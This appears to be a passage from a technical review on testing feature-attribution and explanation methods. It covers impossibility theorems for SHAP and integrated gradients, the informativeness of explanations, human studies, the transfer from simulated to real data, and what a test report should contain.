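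Users may also take a score to mean something that nobody has proved. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied what users can infer from scores about the effect of changing an input. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

- A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline, which may be one reference input or a whole dataset.
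- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the input can vary continuously around its current value, with some of the baseline lying outside the range of changes that interests the user. Its second assumption is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

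Under these assumptions, no rule based on the scores can guarantee better results than guessing. For any such rule, the lowest detection rate across the possible models is no higher than the highest false alarm rate. Three small networks show why. Each has a single input *t*, with a baseline of 0 and a current value of 1.

| Model | Score from SHAP or integrated gradients | Effect of raising *t* from 1 to 1.1 |
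|---|---|---|
| ReLU(*t*) | 1 | +0.1 |
| 2 ReLU(*t*) − 4 ReLU(*t* − 0.75) | 1 | −0.2 |
| 2 ReLU(*t*) − 4 ReLU(*t* − 0.5) | 0 | −0.2 |

Each score correctly gives the difference between the outputs at 1 and at 0. But the first two models respond in opposite directions despite having the same score, and the third model's output changes even though its score is zero. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that did take Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the results.

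The plain gradient gets all three directions right, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved that it always shows whether a model responds to a sufficiently small change. It can fail for larger changes. In the second model, for example, the gradient at 0.7 is positive, but raising *t* to 1 lowers the output from 1.4 to 1.

The theorem only rules out a guarantee that holds for every model, so it doesn't show how often the scores mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and using the scores to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

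The theorem limits what users can conclude from SHAP's scores, but these results do not mean that SHAP calculates its own quantity wrongly. Sarpong and Commey cite the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, but SHAP satisfies both properties in the theorem.

Someone who wants to know how a model responds to a change can make the change and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many runs this takes when the output never changes by more than *L* times the change in the input. If a sensitive model's output moves by at least *ε* somewhere within a distance *δ*, then *n* random trials of one input will detect this with probability

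$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With *L* = 1, *ε* = 0.01 and *δ* = 0.05, five runs detect it 92% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together, and is about 20,000 for ten inputs.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the inputs are strongly correlated. If one model relies more on the first of two correlated inputs, and an equally good model relies more on the second, a ranking must be wrong about one model, change between models, or leave the two inputs unranked. A tester who expects the same ranking each time the model is retrained may therefore fail a faithful tool.

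### When an explanation adds information

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) ask whether an explanation reveals anything about a model's other predictions. They start with all the models the user considers possible, keep those that make the observed prediction, and then keep only those that would also produce the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if, for some samples of other inputs, the last step rules out a pattern of predictions that was still possible before it.

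Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but become informative if the user knows limits on both the size of the gradient and how quickly it can change. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth and informative for trees with a known maximum depth. SHAP's scores for a row depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for points that share at least one value with that row. A deep enough tree can therefore change its predictions for any finite set of rows that share no value with that row, without affecting that row's scores.

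SHAP is also uninformative for a sum of deep trees that each use one input, even though it gives each tree's exact contribution. A tool can therefore be correct and still give no information about what the model will predict for the next applicant.

The definition is strict because it takes into account every model in the class, however unlikely training is to produce it, but lenient because it counts an explanation as informative even if the explanation rules out very little. Testers therefore should not count a pass on shallow trees as a pass for deep ones.

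### Does correctness have to be defined first?

*Explainable AI needs formalization*, a position paper by Stefan Haufe and colleagues, argues that developers are wrong to invent an algorithm first and then look for uses, because the method ends up defining the problem it solves. The paper's example is LIME, whose inventors never specified which inputs it should highlight, so nobody can say that it has highlighted the wrong ones.

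Haufe and colleagues propose six steps: find out what users need to know, state it as a formal problem, design a method for that problem, analyse the method mathematically, test it on data with known answers, and only then improve secondary qualities such as robustness. In their view, benchmarks can give only "partial validation", because no simulated data covers every real situation, but a single counterexample can refute a general claim.

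They also expect different users to need different definitions. For example, a loan applicant needs an explanation that matches the model, while a biologist needs one that matches the data. Readers can accept this argument and still reject Haufe and colleagues' definition of importance, which rules out suppressors. *Position* (2026) makes a similar demand but adds that the definition need not be purely mathematical, as long as it specifies what is being explained and to whom.

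The alternative is to test whether an explanation helps with a particular job, without defining what a correct explanation is. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) first did this without people. They trained a separate model, the agent, to answer a practical question using the information a person would get. If the agent could not learn to answer it, they reasoned, the explanation probably lacked the necessary information. They then asked people the same questions, with 20 participants for each type of explanation.

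In one task, the question was whether raising an input would raise the model's output. In the other, it was whether someone had filled in missing ages with the average age before training the model. The GAM in the table is a model that adds up one curve per input, so its curves serve as the explanation.

| Explanation | Effect of raising an input: agent | People | Filled-in ages: agent | People |
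|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| None | 60.3% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

LIME was the best choice for the first task, and SHAP and GAM were the best choices for the second, so a single ranking of tools would mislead users working on at least one of the tasks. The agent also predicted which explanations would help people, but not how much they would help.

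But the agent's performance measures how much information an explanation carries, not whether the explanation is true. A tool that reversed the sign of every score would do just as well, because the agent would learn to reverse them back, but a person who took the scores at face value would be misled. Chen and colleagues recommend the method only for choosing which explanations to test on people. The dispute with Haufe and colleagues is narrower than it seems, because Chen and colleagues could score the answers only after defining a question with a right answer.

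Studies with people are rare, as the title of *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) indicates, but they can show that a correct explanation is not enough for people to understand an AI. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), Baer, Zhang and colleagues showed 200 people wavy curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, depending on whether a certain section contained a peak or a valley. A heatmap highlighted that section with 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% accuracy, and participants correctly predicted the AI's answer 69%, 62.5%, 54% and 52.5% of the time, respectively, compared with 50% for guessing. Of the 51 people who saw fully correct heatmaps, only 14 could name the pattern afterwards. A tool that improves from 55% to 70% on a correctness test may therefore be no more useful to people.

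### From simulated to real data

A result carries over to real data only if the simulation shares the properties that affect the tool. Chaszczewicz describes a comparison in which a graph tool called SubgraphX did best on artificial graphs, but gradient-based methods did best on three real datasets. In another comparison, researchers wrote a guide to choosing a tool, then found that the best tool for a new dataset was not in the guide. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) notes that testers usually plant a compact pattern in artificial graphs, while the right explanation in a real graph may be spread out.

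A tester can make it more plausible that a result transfers to real data by varying one property of the simulation at a time until the tool fails. If a tool works up to a correlation of 0.5 between inputs, a lender can check whether the correlations in its own data stay below that. Planting a signal in real data also helps. Haufe and colleagues mention brain scans with artificial lesions, which keep the real anatomy as background. A failure carries over to real data only if the simulation is no harder than the real data in any way that matters to the tool, and nobody can check this for the SAE benchmarks.

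Benchmarks also lose value when developers tune their tools to them. Suppose an unsound tool has a 5% chance of passing, and its developer tries 20 versions with independent results. The chance that at least one version passes is 64%. Even if a sound tool is certain to pass within 20 tries, a reported pass then raises confidence that the tool is sound from 50% to only 61%, the same as for the weak test above. Choosing settings after seeing the results, such as the integrated gradients baseline that gives the best score, has the same effect. Retesting on fresh data from the same generator would expose a lucky version. The tester needs formulas the developer has never seen to expose a tool tuned to the generator itself.

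### What a test report should contain

A reader can judge a result only if the report includes the following:

- The truth that the test targets (about the data or about the model) and the question that the tool should answer. For attribution tools, this includes settings such as the baseline and what it means for an input to be absent, which Sarpong and Commey also want every study to state.
- Evidence that the model learned the planted signal, such as how its predictions respond when the tester changes the planted inputs.
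- A null baseline, with the tool's results on pure noise and the scores of tools that ignore the model.
- Results for several random seeds, with separate variation in the data, the training and the tool.
- A range of signal strengths, because a tool can do well with a strong signal and no better than guessing with a weak one, as permutation importance did in Strobl and colleagues' data.
- A pass mark fixed before the test, and the number of versions and settings that the developer tried.

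The pass mark should also allow for an inconclusive result. Before collecting data, Baer and colleagues registered their hypotheses, sample size and analysis plan. They treated a drop of ten percentage points in people's accuracy as the smallest that mattered. Accuracy was 6.6 points lower with 85% correct heatmaps than with fully correct ones, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 14.8 points to a rise of 1.7. They could neither confirm a drop nor rule out one of ten points, so they reported the comparison as inconclusive.
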